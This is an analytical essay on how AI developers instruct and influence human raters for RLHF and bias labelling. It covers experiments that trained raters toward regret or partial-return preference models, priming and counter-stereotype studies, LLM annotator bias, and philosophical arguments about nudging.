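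Readers of a survey normally expect to see its questions, but AI companies' reports often leave out the instructions given to raters. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) found that Google's reports on its early Gemini models didn't explain how the company had trained or screened its raters, beyond broad assurances about best practice. In one of those reports, Google nevertheless said it had trained its reward models to match "human preferences as closely as possible". Without the instructions, a reader can't tell whether those preferences were the raters' own opinions or their best attempt to apply Google's.

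## Can raters be trained to express preferences differently without changing what they value?

AI companies seldom explain how they instruct raters, but Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues openly propose influencing them. RLHF depends on a preference model, an assumption about how raters turn what they value into choices. If raters choose in some other way, the algorithm will infer the wrong values. Researchers usually respond by looking for a more realistic preference model, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest changing how raters choose so that their choices fit the model already in use. They say this changes how people apply their values when choosing, but not the values themselves.

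### Two ways to judge a path

In the grid-map game that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used, a delivery vehicle gains or loses points with each move. The point system, or reward function, stands in for the raters' values. Partial return is the sum of the points r earned over the T moves shown:

partial return = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, observe that nearly all recent work on RLHF, including InstructGPT and Anthropic's early assistant, assumes that raters choose by partial return. They proposed regret as an alternative:

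regret = the sum, over all moves, of V*(s) − Q*(s, a)

Here V*(s) is the most points the vehicle can expect from position s if it makes the best decisions from then on, and Q*(s, a) is the most it can expect if it first makes move a. The difference is what that move costs on average, so a path made up entirely of best moves has a regret of zero. Both models use the logistic function to turn these quantities into the probability that a rater prefers path A to path B:

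P = logistic(partial return of A − partial return of B)

P = logistic(regret of B − regret of A)

Knox and colleagues mention a lottery ticket as a case where the two models disagree. Suppose a ticket costs $1 and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of paying $100, and only money matters. Buying it is worth 0.001 × $100 − $1 = −$0.90 on average. Not buying is worth $0, so it is the better choice, and buying has a regret of $0 − (−$0.90) = $0.90 whether or not the ticket wins.

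| What happened | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Bought and won | 99 | 0.90 |
| Bought and lost | −1 | 0.90 |
| Did not buy | 0 | 0 |

Raters who judge by partial return will almost always prefer "bought and won" to "did not buy", since logistic(99) is almost exactly 1. Raters who judge by regret will prefer it only 29% of the time, since logistic(−0.90) ≈ 0.29. Neither group is irrational, because partial return measures who ended up better off and regret measures who made the better decision.

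Now suppose the raters judge by regret while the algorithm assumes partial return. Because 29% of them prefer the winner, the algorithm infers that winning is worth ln(0.29/0.71) ≈ −0.90 compared with not playing, as if people slightly disliked gaining $99. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) is about this error, in which an algorithm mistakes the quality of a decision for the reward it brought. The error can be harmless, because a program that maximised the inferred reward would still refuse to buy tickets. The opposite mismatch is more dangerous. If raters judge by results, the algorithm assumes regret, and the designer's examples show mostly winners, the algorithm will learn that buying tickets is a good decision.

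### How far the raters moved

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three ways of moving raters towards one model or the other. In the first, they showed raters each path's partial return or regret while the raters compared paths. Each group had 39 to 43 people in the first round of data collection. The first method was a proof of concept, because a designer who can calculate partial return or regret already knows the reward function and doesn't need raters.

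The second method was the training already described, with ten people per group. The designers also told raters what not to base their choices on. They told those learning partial return, for instance, not to favour a vehicle because it looked likely to score more later.

The third method changed only the question, with nine people per group. The researchers asked the control group "Which path do you prefer?" They asked the others either which path had "better immediate outcomes", to encourage partial return, or which reflected "better decision-making", to encourage regret. They had shortlisted several wordings and voted on which would steer people best.

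The table gives the share of choices that matched each rule, including two follow-up experiments.

| Method | Rule encouraged | Control group | Influenced group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the quantity | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Displaying the quantity | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% |
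| Training, then a new game | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Rewording the question | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Rewording the question | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |
| Rewording, in a game with chance events | Regret | 65.9% | 61.2% |
| Rewording, in a game with chance events | Change in expected return | 67.8% | 69.4% |

Displaying the quantities and training people both had clear effects. Rewording did much less, and only the question about immediate outcomes brought choices significantly closer to the intended rule. The last row concerns a third rule, which compares the vehicle's prospects at the start and end of a path and so gives credit for good luck. The question meant to encourage this rule didn't significantly change how well the rule fitted people's choices, but by a statistical measure of fit, it unintentionally made their choices significantly more like regret. A designer therefore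 can't assume that rewording a question will push raters in the intended direction.

These groups are small. The statistical tests also treat each choice as separate evidence, even though one person made up to 50 choices, so the results are less certain than the tests imply. The groups also lost members at different rates. The designers dropped people who scored poorly on a quiz about the game, or who ever preferred a path that ended in a collision with a sheep to one that didn't. In the training experiment, they dropped 9 of the 19 people in the control group and 9 of the 19 who learned partial return, but only 1 of the 11 who learned regret.

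That difference may mean that learning regret also helped people understand the game better. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that if understanding explained the results, one group's choices would fit both rules best. Instead, each trained group's choices fitted its own rule best.

### When the learned reward functions improved

The aim was to learn better reward functions, but the results on that were less consistent. The researchers had a simulated vehicle drive according to each learned reward function and scored its driving by the true point system, with 0 for random driving and 1 for the best possible. They called scores above 0.9 near-optimal.

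When raters were shown the quantities, their choices produced near-optimal driving more often than the control group's did, except with the largest training sets for partial return, where the two groups were equal. Teaching raters a rule worked well for regret but poorly for partial return when the algorithm assumed the same rule, even though both groups followed their rules about equally closely.

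The researchers traced much of this failure to their choice of paths. If two paths have the same number of moves, adding a point to every move doesn't change which has the higher total, so the algorithm can't determine whether each move earns or loses points. If it gets this wrong, the vehicle may never finish its delivery. Comparisons where one path ends early can resolve the ambiguity, but only 72 of the 500 pairs were of that kind. When the researchers added 50 artificial comparisons in which one vehicle reached its destination early, the partial return algorithm did better with every group's data.

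With larger training sets, the partial return algorithm also learned more from raters trained in regret than from raters trained in partial return. This is awkward for the proposal, since the raters who fitted the algorithm's assumption were less useful. The harmless mismatch in the lottery example may explain this result. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest much the same explanation but leave it for later work.

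Both reworded questions led to near-optimal driving more often than the neutral question did. But the question about decision-making hadn't made people's choices follow regret any more closely, so its benefit came from something else or from chance.

### Did their values stay the same?

The experiments can't show that raters kept their values, because the designers never measured those values. They supplied the point system and tested whether people had learned it. Only "to maximize profit" earned full marks on the quiz question about the goal of the game. A rater who thought hitting a sheep deserved more than the 50-point penalty could express that only in ways the designers would count as mistakes.

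The trained raters weren't really expressing preferences either. In the main task, the designers asked one group which path had the "highest score so far" and the other which had the highest possible final score. Adding up points is unlikely to change anyone's values, so the claim that training left the raters' values unchanged is probably true of this game. But the raters were answering an arithmetic problem the designers had set, which in Coyne's terms made them an extension of the designers.

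In a survey at the end, raters scored their agreement with the rule they had been taught from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). The average was 6.3 for those trained in regret and 4.2 for those trained in partial return. Yet both groups followed their rules about 75% of the time, so people complied just as well with a rule they had doubts about. The untrained group's choices already matched regret 69% of the time, so training in regret may mostly have helped people do what they were inclined to do anyway, while training in partial return worked against their inclinations. The training could have influenced the ratings, which came afterwards, but a designer who checked only compliance would have missed the difference between the groups.

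If training teaches only a way of expressing values, people should be able to use it with a different set of values. The researchers tested this by moving trained raters to a game set in space with new point values. The partial return group applied its rule well in the new game, but the regret group did no better than the control group. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the regret group was tired. Its members found it harder to concentrate and felt less able to calculate regret, although they agreed with their rule more than the partial return group agreed with theirs. There was also less room for improvement, because 73% of the control group's choices already matched regret. The explanation is plausible, but the study still provides no evidence that raters can learn regret, the more useful of the two rules, in one setting and apply it in another.

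Separating values from their expression also poses a more general difficulty. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe behaviour as the product of a reward function and a "planner", everything that turns a person's values into actions, including their biases. They prove that any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, given a suitable planner. For example, someone who competently pursues a goal acts exactly like someone who has the opposite goal and always does what serves it worst. Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't help, because the two are about equally simple. Some assumption about what people value, or about what counts as reasonable behaviour, has to come from outside the observations.

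Suppose a rater used to prefer buying a winning lottery ticket to not buying one, and after training prefers not buying. The rater may be applying the same values by a new rule, or may now value something different, and the choices are consistent with both explanations. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues can reasonably assume that their raters' values stayed the same, because they had told the raters what the points were worth.

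To teach regret outside such a game, a designer has to say what counts as a loss. If a rater enjoys the suspense of a lottery as much as an extra dollar, buying the ticket is worth $0.10 on average, and not buying is the decision with regret. A trainer who marks "bought the ticket" as the worse decision ignores that enjoyment. In the earlier example of betting advice, Birch could train raters to pick the answer that "reflects better decision-making" and correct them whenever they chose the tips. Every correction would depend on Birch's view of gambling, even if Birch said it had taught them only how to judge decisions.

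Whether to judge people by their decisions or by the results can be a moral question. One driver gets home safely after drinking heavily, while another, sober and careful, hits a child who runs into the road. People disagree about how much luck should affect how we judge them. Training raters to ignore luck would settle that disagreement for them, even if the designer thought of it as a technical adjustment.

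The choice between regret and partial return may not matter much for ordinary chatbot comparisons. According to Knox and colleagues, the two rules give identical predictions when two paths start in the same place, end the task and involve no chance. Two complete answers to one prompt meet these conditions if nobody considers what happens next. The rules can give different predictions in longer conversations, where one reply comforts a grieving user immediately and another asks a question that might lead to better help later. To judge those replies by regret, a rater must know how the conversation could best continue, and people who disagree about what the user needs will disagree about that too. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that their regret model is less realistic where people lack expertise, because it relies on people being able to recognise the best decisions.

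### Is leaving raters alone any more neutral?

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' best reply is that every RLHF algorithm already assumes some model of how people choose. Even with untrained raters, a designer must therefore use that model to infer values from choices. If the model is wrong, the result misrepresents the raters, as when the algorithm in the lottery example inferred that people dislike winning.

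Such errors can be serious. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, found that when a method infers a reward function from someone's behaviour, a slightly wrong model of that behaviour can lead to very large errors. Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more hopeful. They also constructed small biases that caused arbitrarily large errors, but under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the inferred reward is at most proportional to the error in the model. Both analyses concern people's actions, whereas raters compare finished examples, so they support the reply mainly by analogy.

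In the simulations in *Human irrationality* (2021), using the wrong model of the person did far more damage than the person's irrational behaviour. One simulated person could see only a few steps ahead and went for a nearby reward, unaware of another further off. An algorithm that assumed the person had seen both would infer that the nearby reward was worth nearly as much as the other, or more. This supports Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' view that the model and the person should match, but a designer could make them match by changing either one.

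Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, change the algorithm. Their example is a robot looking for treasure on a grid. One path goes a single step left to the edge, and the other takes two steps right, towards the treasure. A person who wrongly believes that the robot will leave the left edge and reappear on the right will prefer the path to the left. An algorithm that assumes regret takes the person's beliefs to be correct, so it infers that they value being at the left edge. The alternative scores each path by its "bootstrapped return":

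bootstrapped return = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T + V(end)

V(end) is the person's estimate of what will follow, which may be wrong. When the algorithm fits r and V separately, the mistake about the edge goes into V, and r still shows that the person wants the treasure. Marklund and Van Roy prove that r then reflects the person's goals, assuming that a reward function can represent what the person wants and that the person compares paths using a consistent picture of how events would continue. The second assumption would fail for raters who construct their preferences during the task and imagine a different future each time someone rewords the question. Even so, the method corrects for one kind of error without teaching raters anything.

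Another advantage of changing the algorithm is that it preserves the raters' original choices. If researchers later find a better preference model, they can fit it to the same data. Trained raters' choices conform to the old model, and nobody can work out from them what the raters would otherwise have chosen. A designer could limit this loss by leaving some raters untrained, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did.

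The reply is strongest where designers can check the result against something other than the raters. For example, the designer of a delivery robot can count late parcels and collisions, and training raters has helped if it reduces both. On a contested question, the designer may have little to report except that the preference model now predicts raters' choices more accurately. Training will tend to raise that accuracy whether or not the model is good. Here, it raised accuracy to about 75% for both rules, including the one that led to poor driving.

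Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe their questions, lessons and dropped participants in detail, so readers can see how much of this conformity the researchers produced. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), one of whom also worked on the training study, examined OpenAI's public alignment reports and product documents from 2017 onwards. They concluded that current disclosure about RLHF doesn't allow meaningful evaluation from the standpoint of people with different values. If a company with similar disclosure trained its raters to fit its preference model, outsiders could easily mistake the raters' conformity for evidence that the model had captured what the raters value.

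## Do priming and counter-stereotype exposure remove a bias or add one?

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues wanted to leave their raters' values unchanged. Designers who use priming or counter-stereotype exposure want to change raters' judgments because they think prejudice is distorting them. The new judgments should be more accurate if the designers are right, but the designers add a distortion if they are wrong or overcorrect.

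### Is there a bias to correct?

Raters seem to draw on stereotypes. In *Investigating Labeler Bias in Face Annotation for Machine Learning*, Haliburton, Ghebremedhin and colleagues (2023) asked 98 people to guess strangers' incomes from photographs, using a slider from low to high. Each person saw 14 portraits with neutral expressions, a man and a woman from each of seven ethnic groups. The stranger's ethnicity explained about 35% of the variation in guesses that other factors in the analysis didn't account for. The raters came in equal numbers from the same seven groups, so a diverse team was not enough to prevent the pattern.

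Haliburton and colleagues had no record of the strangers' real incomes, and average incomes differ between ethnic groups in many countries. The study therefore shows that raters used ethnicity as a clue, but not how wrong their guesses were. It also found a correlation of 0.77 between guessed income and perceived status, but this is weaker evidence of stereotyping than it seems, because looking high-status and looking well paid are nearly the same thing.

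Dialect can affect judgments in a similar way. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) tested two sentences on Perspective, a toxic-comment detector trained on crowdworkers' labels. "I saw him yesterday" got a toxicity score of 6%, and "I saw his ass yesterday" got 95%, although speakers of African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans, don't hear the second sentence as toxic.

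In two large collections of labelled tweets, raters were more likely to mark a tweet as offensive or abusive if its vocabulary resembled African American English (AAE), with correlations of 0.42 and 0.35. A classifier trained on the first collection exaggerated the pattern. Among tweets that raters had not marked as offensive, it flagged 46% of those in AAE and 9% of those in the English typical of white users. In a separate collection, it rated AAE tweets 39% likely to be offensive on average, about twice the figure for the others.

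Sap and colleagues count that last gap as bias because they assume that the average tweet is equally toxic in both dialects. They acknowledge that checking this would take a deep understanding of how different communities use profanity. The assumption is reasonable but untested, so the two sentences about seeing someone yesterday, which mean the same thing, are better evidence.

### Telling raters who wrote a tweet

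Sap and colleagues then tested whether context would change raters' judgments. They sampled 1,351 tweets and collected five ratings of each under three conditions, with different workers from Amazon's crowdwork platform in each. The 110 workers in the control group saw only the tweet. The 143 workers in the dialect group also saw which dialect an AI system had detected. The 81 workers in the race group saw the author's likely race instead. Everyone answered whether the tweet was offensive to them and whether it could be offensive to anyone. For tweets in AAE, the answers were:

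| Question | Answer | Control | Dialect priming | Race priming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive to anyone? | Yes | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
| | Maybe | 25.1% | 22.7% | 28.4% |
| | No | 32.3% | 44.1% | 41.4% |
| Offensive to you? | Yes | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |
| | Maybe | 12.5% | 12.8% | 15.0% |
| | No | 60.6% | 64.0% | 67.0% |

Both kinds of priming significantly lowered ratings of how offensive a tweet was to anyone, but only race priming significantly lowered ratings of how offensive it was to the rater. Majority voting can enlarge such shifts. If 42.5% of unprimed raters and 30.1% of primed raters would call a particular tweet offensive, priming lowers the chance that a majority of five raters would call it offensive from about 36% to about 16%.

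The treatment that Sap and colleagues call priming did more than draw attention to dialect or race. Both primed groups read that certain words are usually less toxic when a minority uses them. The instructions named a reclaimed form of the n-word and the suffix "-ass" as harmless among Black speakers. The race group also saw worked examples, in which the researchers had marked both tweets by Black authors as not toxic and most tweets by white authors as toxic. Parmar and colleagues found that crowdworkers copy patterns from examples, so some raters may simply have learned that tweets by Black authors are not toxic.

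The published instructions also included a warning that workers whose answers were "very different from what we're looking for" might get less work in future. The paper doesn't make clear whether the control group saw this warning. The treatment therefore combined information with a rule and possibly a motive to comply, so the experiment can't show the effect of attention alone.

### Information or embarrassment?

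One explanation of the results is that the raters learned something. About 75% of them were white, and a rater who hears an insult in "I saw his ass yesterday" has misunderstood the sentence. Explaining the phrase is like correcting a mistranslation and makes the rater's judgment better evidence of whether the sentence is offensive.

The other explanation is that the raters didn't want to seem racist. Sap and colleagues mention this possibility, citing research on how the wish not to appear prejudiced can affect people's use of stereotypes. If this explanation is right, some raters still found the tweets offensive but stopped saying so, and the labels became a less accurate record of what the raters thought.

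Comparing answers to the two questions helps a little in separating the effect of information from that of embarrassment. Raters predict other people's reactions when they judge whether a tweet could offend anyone, so facts about how Black speakers use a word are directly relevant. When raters say whether a tweet offends them, they report a feeling, which facts change less reliably and which a rater worried about appearances has more reason to hide. Dialect priming clearly changed the predictions and had little effect on the reported feelings, which is roughly what we would expect if raters were responding to information. Race priming changed both, so embarrassment more plausibly played a part there.

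The "maybe" answers fit this interpretation. A rater who has learned that a word is harmless should answer "no", while one who feels awkward about answering "yes" might answer "maybe" instead. On the question about anyone, "maybe" became less common with dialect priming and more common with race priming, but only by two or three percentage points.

But the author's race is also relevant information, because a reclaimed word can be friendly from a Black writer and insulting from a white writer imitating the dialect. The race group had this information, while the dialect group could only infer it. The paper also reports no direct comparison of the two primed groups on personal offence, so the effects may not differ even though only one was significant.

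The fall in "offensive to anyone" is puzzling if raters took the question literally. In the control group, 26.9% of answers reported personal offence, so some people evidently find such tweets offensive, at least when they don't know who wrote them. Primed raters may have judged whether the tweet would offend people who understood it. That is often the more useful question, but it would mean the primed and unprimed groups were answering different questions.

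Even if raters only learned facts, nobody knows how many of these tweets really were offensive. If the right figure were 36%, the control group's rate would have been 6.5 percentage points too high, the dialect group's 2.9 points too low and the race group's 5.9 points too low. If it were 25%, all three groups would have marked too many tweets as offensive. The paper doesn't give separate results for raters who speak AAE, which would have helped. It also doesn't separate slang from real abuse, so primed raters may have excused some insults as well.

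A critic could also object that race priming leads raters to judge the same words differently depending on the author's race, which looks like a new bias. Sap and colleagues conclude that text alone doesn't determine whether it is offensive, which is hard to deny for reclaimed words. But a classifier usually receives only the text. If it learns from these labels, it may label the words inoffensive for anyone who writes that way. A chatbot's reward model has a similar limitation, because a conversation may contain no reliable sign of who is asking.

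### Agreement with experts

A different kind of priming tries to help raters consider other people's perspectives. In *Labeling In Their Shoes*, Kwon, Clark and colleagues (2025) tested "cognitive empathy priming" on people labelling sexist content. Primed raters matched an expert consensus 8 to 20 percentage points more often than unprimed raters did. Kwon and colleagues also report that primed raters agreed much more with one another. Language models trained on the primed labels agreed with the experts about 16% better than models trained on ordinary labels. According to *Putting Yourself in Someone Else’s Shoes*, a seminar summary of the research, training on ordinary labels made models perform worse.

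Priming moved the raters' judgments closer to the experts', and models trained on the raters' labels moved the same way. Because the experts set the standard for both, the models' improvement isn't independent evidence that the labels were better. Kwon and colleagues say the results hold when they allow for possible bias among the experts, but their one-page publication doesn't explain how they checked this or who the experts were.

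Experts are a good standard for part of this task, because a specialist may recognise a coded insult that a rater has never met. Whether a joke about women drivers is sexist or just stale depends more on values, where experts have opinions like anyone else. A designer who chooses the experts and then primes raters to agree with them comes close to having the raters repeat the designer's own judgment.

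Priming can also raise raters' agreement with experts while making one kind of error more common. Suppose experts consider 40 of 100 posts sexist. Unprimed raters flag 25 of those 40 and 15 of the other 60, so they agree with the experts on 70 posts. After priming, they flag 38 of the 40 and 18 of the other 60. Agreement rises to 80 posts, but the number of posts wrongly flagged also rises, from 15 to 18.

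The designer must also decide whose perspective raters should take. Raters who imagine being the woman a post describes will probably find more sexism than raters who imagine being the man who wrote it as a joke. Either exercise could broaden a rater's view, but choosing one means deciding whose reaction matters more.

### Reminding raters of their own bias

A designer can avoid favouring a particular perspective by warning raters that their opinions may affect their answers. *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (2023) describes a 2019 experiment in which Christoph Hube, Besnik Fetahu and Ujwal Gadiraju had crowdworkers label statements on controversial topics as neutral or opinionated. The researchers gave workers "awareness reminders" to think about how controversial the topics were and how their own opinions might bias them. In another method, "social projection",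 they asked workers to choose the label they thought most other workers would choose.

Social projection made the labels more consistent. *Design Choices for Crowdsourcing Implicit Discourse Relations* (2023) credits both methods with reducing bias.

Bias has a clearer meaning in this task than in the study of tweets. An earlier paper by Hube, Fetahu and Gadiraju, *LimitBias! Measuring Worker Biases in the Crowdsourced Collection of Subjective Judgments*, measured it by comparing workers' opinions on a topic with the labels they gave. If supporters of gun control call "Guns make homes more dangerous" neutral and opponents call it opinionated, the workers' politics are affecting a judgment about wording. A reminder that narrows that gap has reduced a bias by a standard that favours neither side. The designer should still check whether both sides changed their labels, because one side may simply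 have moved toward the other.

The same reminder would not suit a designer who wanted to know what raters value. A rater who has to pick the better of two answers about abortion has little left to judge by after reading that personal opinions may bias the choice. Social projection may make workers more consistent because they share an idea of what most people think, but that idea may be wrong. On questions about race or gender, it may be the stereotype that the designer wants to remove.

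### Counter-stereotype exposure in psychology

Counter-stereotype exposure tries to weaken the stereotype itself. Most of the evidence comes from psychology, and much of it goes back to a 2001 experiment by Nilanjana Dasgupta and Anthony Greenwald. Kurdi, Sanchez and colleagues describe and repeat the experiment in *(When) Do Counterattitudinal Exemplars Shift Implicit Racial Evaluations?* (2024). Eighteen white and Asian American students took what they thought was a quiz about well-known Americans, in which all the Black people were admired, such as Martin Luther King, Jr. and Michael Jordan, and all the white people were notorious, such as Al Capone and the serial killer Jeffrey Dahmer. Another 15 students took a similar quiz about flowers and insects.

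Everyone then took an Implicit Association Test (IAT). In one round, people press one key for white names and pleasant words and another for Black names and unpleasant words. Another round reverses the pairings. People who are faster and more accurate in the first round have what psychologists call an implicit preference for white people. The students who had seen the famous Americans showed much less of this preference. The groups' averages differed by almost a full standard deviation (Cohen's d = 0.94). But the groups didn't differ when the researchers asked the students directly how they felt about Black and white people.

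Later studies found much smaller effects. Joy-Gaba and Nosek (2010) used large samples and found effects of 0.17 and 0.14. Kurdi and colleagues, who include Dasgupta, ran the experiment online with 1,108 Americans and found an effect of 0.02. They then recovered the original instructions, repeated the experiment with 360 people, and found an effect of −0.04.

The effect returned when people noticed the pattern. Kurdi and colleagues told one group beforehand that they would see admired Black people and disliked white people, and found an effect of 0.18. In another experiment, exposure also worked when people only had to learn how two types of face went with two types of description, though telling them the pattern worked better. So a designer can't rely on exposure if raters don't notice the pattern. Raters who notice it may guess its purpose, and the designer again has to ask whether they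 have changed or are just cooperating.

The quiz didn't represent either group fairly, because it countered one lopsided association by presenting the opposite one. It didn't add a bias in these experiments, though that approach seems likely to, because even people who knew the pattern still showed an average implicit preference for white people.

Other methods also have short-lived effects. *Reducing implicit racial preferences* (2014) reports a research contest that compared 17 methods, eight of which lowered IAT scores. According to the researchers' summary for SPSP, *Research contest reducing implicit racial biases*, four of five attempts with counter-stereotype examples succeeded. The most effective was a story in which a white man attacks the reader and a Black man rescues them, with an effect size of 0.49. None of the methods consistently changed people's stated preferences.

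Asking people to take a Black person's perspective didn't work in the contest, which measured automatic associations. Empathy priming succeeded on a different measure, agreement with experts, in the study by Kwon and colleagues. Empathy might help raters apply a standard without changing their associations.

Lai, Skinner and colleagues (2016), in the second part of *Reducing Implicit Racial Preferences*, tested how long the effects last. In two studies totalling 6,321 people, all nine procedures lowered IAT scores immediately, but none had an effect after a delay of several hours to several days. One of the nine was a sham, so a lower score need not mean less prejudice. They also cite an early version of a meta-analysis by Patrick Forscher and colleagues, which found that only 22 of 585 studies had measured effects beyond a single session. Nine found lasting change, seven found none and six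 had mixed results.

Even a brief influence on raters can have a lasting effect on a model, but raters who work for weeks would need repeated exposure. Otherwise, they could apply one standard early in a session and another later.

Lower IAT scores also may not lead to different labels. Labelling is a form of behaviour, and Meissner, Grigutsch and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting Behavior With Implicit Measures*, conclude that the IAT and similar tests predict behaviour only weakly. The tests add almost nothing to what researchers can learn by asking people directly. A designer who wants less prejudiced labels should therefore measure the labels rather than rely on IAT scores.

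### What happens with raters?

No published experiment appears to have tested counter-stereotype exposure on raters who produce training data. The nearest evidence comes from *The Impact of Digital Nudging Techniques*, a study of 120 crowd participants who chose teammates for an innovation project. It found that priming them with counter-stereotypes and a message about multiculturalism discouraged them from choosing people from other regions. Showing them how diverse their team was, together with recommendations, made their choices more diverse. The priming combined two messages, and choosing teammates is not labelling, but the result is a reason not to assume exposure works as intended.

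Some designers already use a milder version. For *FACET* (2023), a dataset for testing whether image recognition is fair, raters labelled people in photographs by categories such as "doctor". To reduce bias, the guidelines included at least one example of each category that was more stereotypically male and one that was more stereotypically female. Nobody compared these raters with others given different guidelines, so the effect is unknown. This approach is still easier to defend than a quiz that shows only admirable people from one group and criminals from another. The examples show that women can be doctors, which is true, without suggesting that any particular woman in the photographs is one.

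Correcting a stereotype can also involve first teaching it to raters. *Challenges in Annotating Datasets to Quantify Bias in Under-represented Society* (2023), which draws on work with data about New Zealand, notes that some raters don't know the stereotypes they have to find. These raters need training, but showing them harmful material raises ethical problems.

### Corrections that overshoot

Developers have often trained AI models, including those that now label data, to avoid discrimination. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) tested 19 models in early 2026 and collected more than four million judgments. In one experiment, the models judged pairs of short biographies that differed only in the name. In another, they judged texts with the same content in standard American English and in African American English (AAE).

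All 19 models were more likely to call someone hireable if the person had a Black name (by an average of 3.1 percentage points) or an Arab name (by 7.6 points) rather than a white one. Earlier studies of human employers had found the opposite bias. Yet 18 of the models rated people with Black names as less self-disciplined. When the dialect changed instead of the name, all 19 models rated writers of African American English (AAE) as less hireable, by an average of 30.5 points, and 18 rated messages in AAE as more toxic. The toxicity result resembles the bias that Sap and colleagues found in data labelled by people.

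In the experiment with names, the biographies are identical, so equal treatment means giving the same answer for both names, and an intervention overshoots if it leaves a gap in favour of the minority name. Sap and colleagues' study has no such benchmark, because nobody knows what share of its tweets should count as offensive.

The dialect experiment is harder to interpret. The largest gap, 77 points, was in whether a text sounded professional, and those ratings might simply reflect how employers tend to hear AAE. But that defence doesn't apply to the finding that 16 of the models rated AAE writers as less intelligent.

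Törnberg suspects that developers overcorrected for discrimination by name in hiring because it is well known and easy to test. That is plausible, but the study didn't compare the models before and after the training that might have caused the overcorrection. Whatever the cause, someone who tested only names and hiring could conclude that the models had no bias against minorities, or even favoured them.

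Human raters could show the same uneven pattern if a designer corrects only the bias that is easiest to see. Sap and colleagues' race priming instructions encouraged leniency towards Black authors, but one worked example in them, perhaps by mistake, marked a Latino author's complaint about "stupid traffic lights" as toxic.

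## What do the arguments over nudging imply for raters?

Priming and counter-stereotype exposure aim to change what raters choose while leaving every answer open to them. Governments and companies do much the same to the public with nudges. A nudge changes how people encounter a choice so that more pick a particular option, without forbidding any option or changing incentives much. Philosophers and economists have argued about nudges since the early 2000s, and a designer could borrow several of their arguments to defend preparing raters.

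### The cafeteria argument

Sunstein and Thaler's *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron* (2003) starts from the finding that people's preferences are often ill-formed, so default rules, framing and starting points will influence their choices whatever anyone intends. *Libertarian Paternalism*, from socialscience.international, retells their example of a cafeteria director who notices that customers buy more of the food they see early in the line. The food has to go in some order, so the director will affect what people eat even by ignoring the pattern, and may as well put the fruit before the cake. Customers who want cake can still take it, which is why Sunstein and Thaler call their paternalism libertarian.

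Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein argue that a nudge must make people better off by those people's own judgment. Their 2008 book *Nudge* adds a publicity principle, borrowed from the philosopher John Rawls, that bars a government from adopting any policy it would be unable or unwilling to defend openly to its citizens.

The cafeteria argument, that food has to be put in some order, covers some of what designers do to raters. Two answers must appear in some order, the question needs some wording, and Kern and colleagues got a different mix of labels from each of their five layouts. But Birch, the invented company in the earlier example, also shows its raters a paragraph about gambling debts before they compare answers about betting. The argument doesn't cover that paragraph, because Birch could leave it out.

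Designers can't avoid influencing each rater, but they can often avoid pushing all of them in the same direction. If half the raters see answer A first and half see answer B first, the two influences will roughly cancel. This helps because a designer usually wants to know how a group of raters answers. It wouldn't help the cafeteria director, who cares about what each customer eats. The designer still has to decide which wordings and orders to rotate, and that decision could favour one side.

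### Who steers, and who can see it

The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch argue that deliberate influence is worse than accidental influence. Even if unshaped choices would have been just as flawed, they write, calculated shaping "still imposes the will of one agent on another" (quoted in Collins, *Do nudges diminish autonomy?*). More broadly, they worry that nudges can weaken people's control over their own deliberation, a concern discussed in Gingerich (2015), *The Political Morality of Nudges in Healthcare*. They admit that rational persuasion is rarely pure, since a soft smile or an air of authority may persuade more than the argument does, but they think the persuader's aim still makes a large difference.

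Suppose two companies put their questions about hate speech and offensive language on one screen, the layout that gave Kern and colleagues the fewest hate speech labels. One does it to save clicks, and the other because it wants a permissive model. On Hausman and Welch's view, only the second company has imposed its will on the raters. That seems right about blame. But users would get the same model from both companies, so good intentions don't make the labels a better record of what people think.

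Bovens (2008), in *The Ethics of Nudge*, suspects that nudges work best "in the dark", which would give the people who use them a reason to hide them. He distinguishes announcing that a government uses a certain kind of nudge from letting people detect a particular nudge when they meet it. Labelling every instance would be too much to ask, but he thinks a watchful person should be able to unmask each one. Raters can see Birch's paragraph, but users of the finished model can't, however watchful they are, so a nudge can meet Bovens's standard for raters and fail it for users.

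An essay in The Philosophers' Magazine disputes the claim that nudges bypass reasoning. It argues that critics and defenders of nudging share a mistaken view of the mind, and that nudging need not be manipulative or disrespectful. For instance, some people take a default as a recommendation, and following sound advice is reasonable.

Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, accepts that nudging is compatible with good reasoning but worries that designers can rely on people to guide themselves towards the designers' ends. A rater may likewise read Birch's paragraph, think carefully about debt and choose the cautious answer for a good reason, as Birch planned. Birch therefore can't answer its critics just by showing that its raters were thinking.

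### The chooser nobody has found

Designers who say they are removing bias often claim that the new answer is what the raters would have said if the bias hadn't interfered, which is more than Sunstein and Thaler's argument requires. Economists call this kind of reconstruction preference purification. It treats departures from rational choice as mistakes and tries to work out what people would have preferred if they had reasoned correctly.

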